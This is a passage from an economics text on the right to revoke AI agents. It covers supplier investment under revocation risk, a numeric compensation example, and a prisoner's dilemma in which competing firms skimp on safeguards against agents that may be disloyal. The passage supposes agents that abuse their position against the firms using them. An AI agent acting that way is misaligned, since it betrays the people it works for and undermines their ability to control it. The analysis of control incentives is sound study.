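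Revocability can also reduce initiative, because employees look harder for good projects when they expect to have real authority over them. An AI agent may not lose motivation in this way, but its supplier may invest less in the work. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user whose agent operates her account on an online platform. The user and the supplier invest too little in making the arrangement work if the platform can shut the agent out at will, and the supplier invests too little in safety if the platform can never refuse. They propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet a published standard, which would include the user's right to revoke. Their conclusions come from a model and illustrative simulations, with no data from actual platforms.

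The same problem can arise between a firm and its supplier. Suppose the supplier could spend 100 on adapting its agent to the firm's billing system and would earn 150 from this if the firm kept the agent. If the supplier expects a 40 per cent chance that the firm will remove an innocent agent, its expected return is only 90 and it won't adapt the agent. Promising to revoke only on clear proof would often make the firm act too late. The firm would do better to keep its freedom to revoke and pay the supplier 25 whenever it removes an innocent agent, which raises the expected return to 100, just enough to cover the cost of adapting. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that contracts include compensation for cancelled tasks.

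Competition can make even a worthwhile measure hard to keep. Suppose two firms each use an agent that is 80 per cent likely to be loyal. A careful firm gives up 20 per cent of its agent's honest output to keep r at 1, while a careless firm gives up nothing and has an r of 0.5. If only one firm is careful, it loses another 20 per cent of output to its rival as customers who want faster service switch.

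| | Value to the first firm | Value to the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Only the first is careful | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Only the second is careful | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Both are careless | 4.3 | 4.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms are careless and get 4.3 instead of 5.4. Careless firms may not learn from experience, because four in five of them have a loyal agent and will never suffer an abuse. These firms will look better managed to their competitors. Customers could change the result by avoiding careless firms, but they would need to know which firms those were. If they don't, a firm that would not pay for revocability on its own could still gain from a law that made every firm pay for it.
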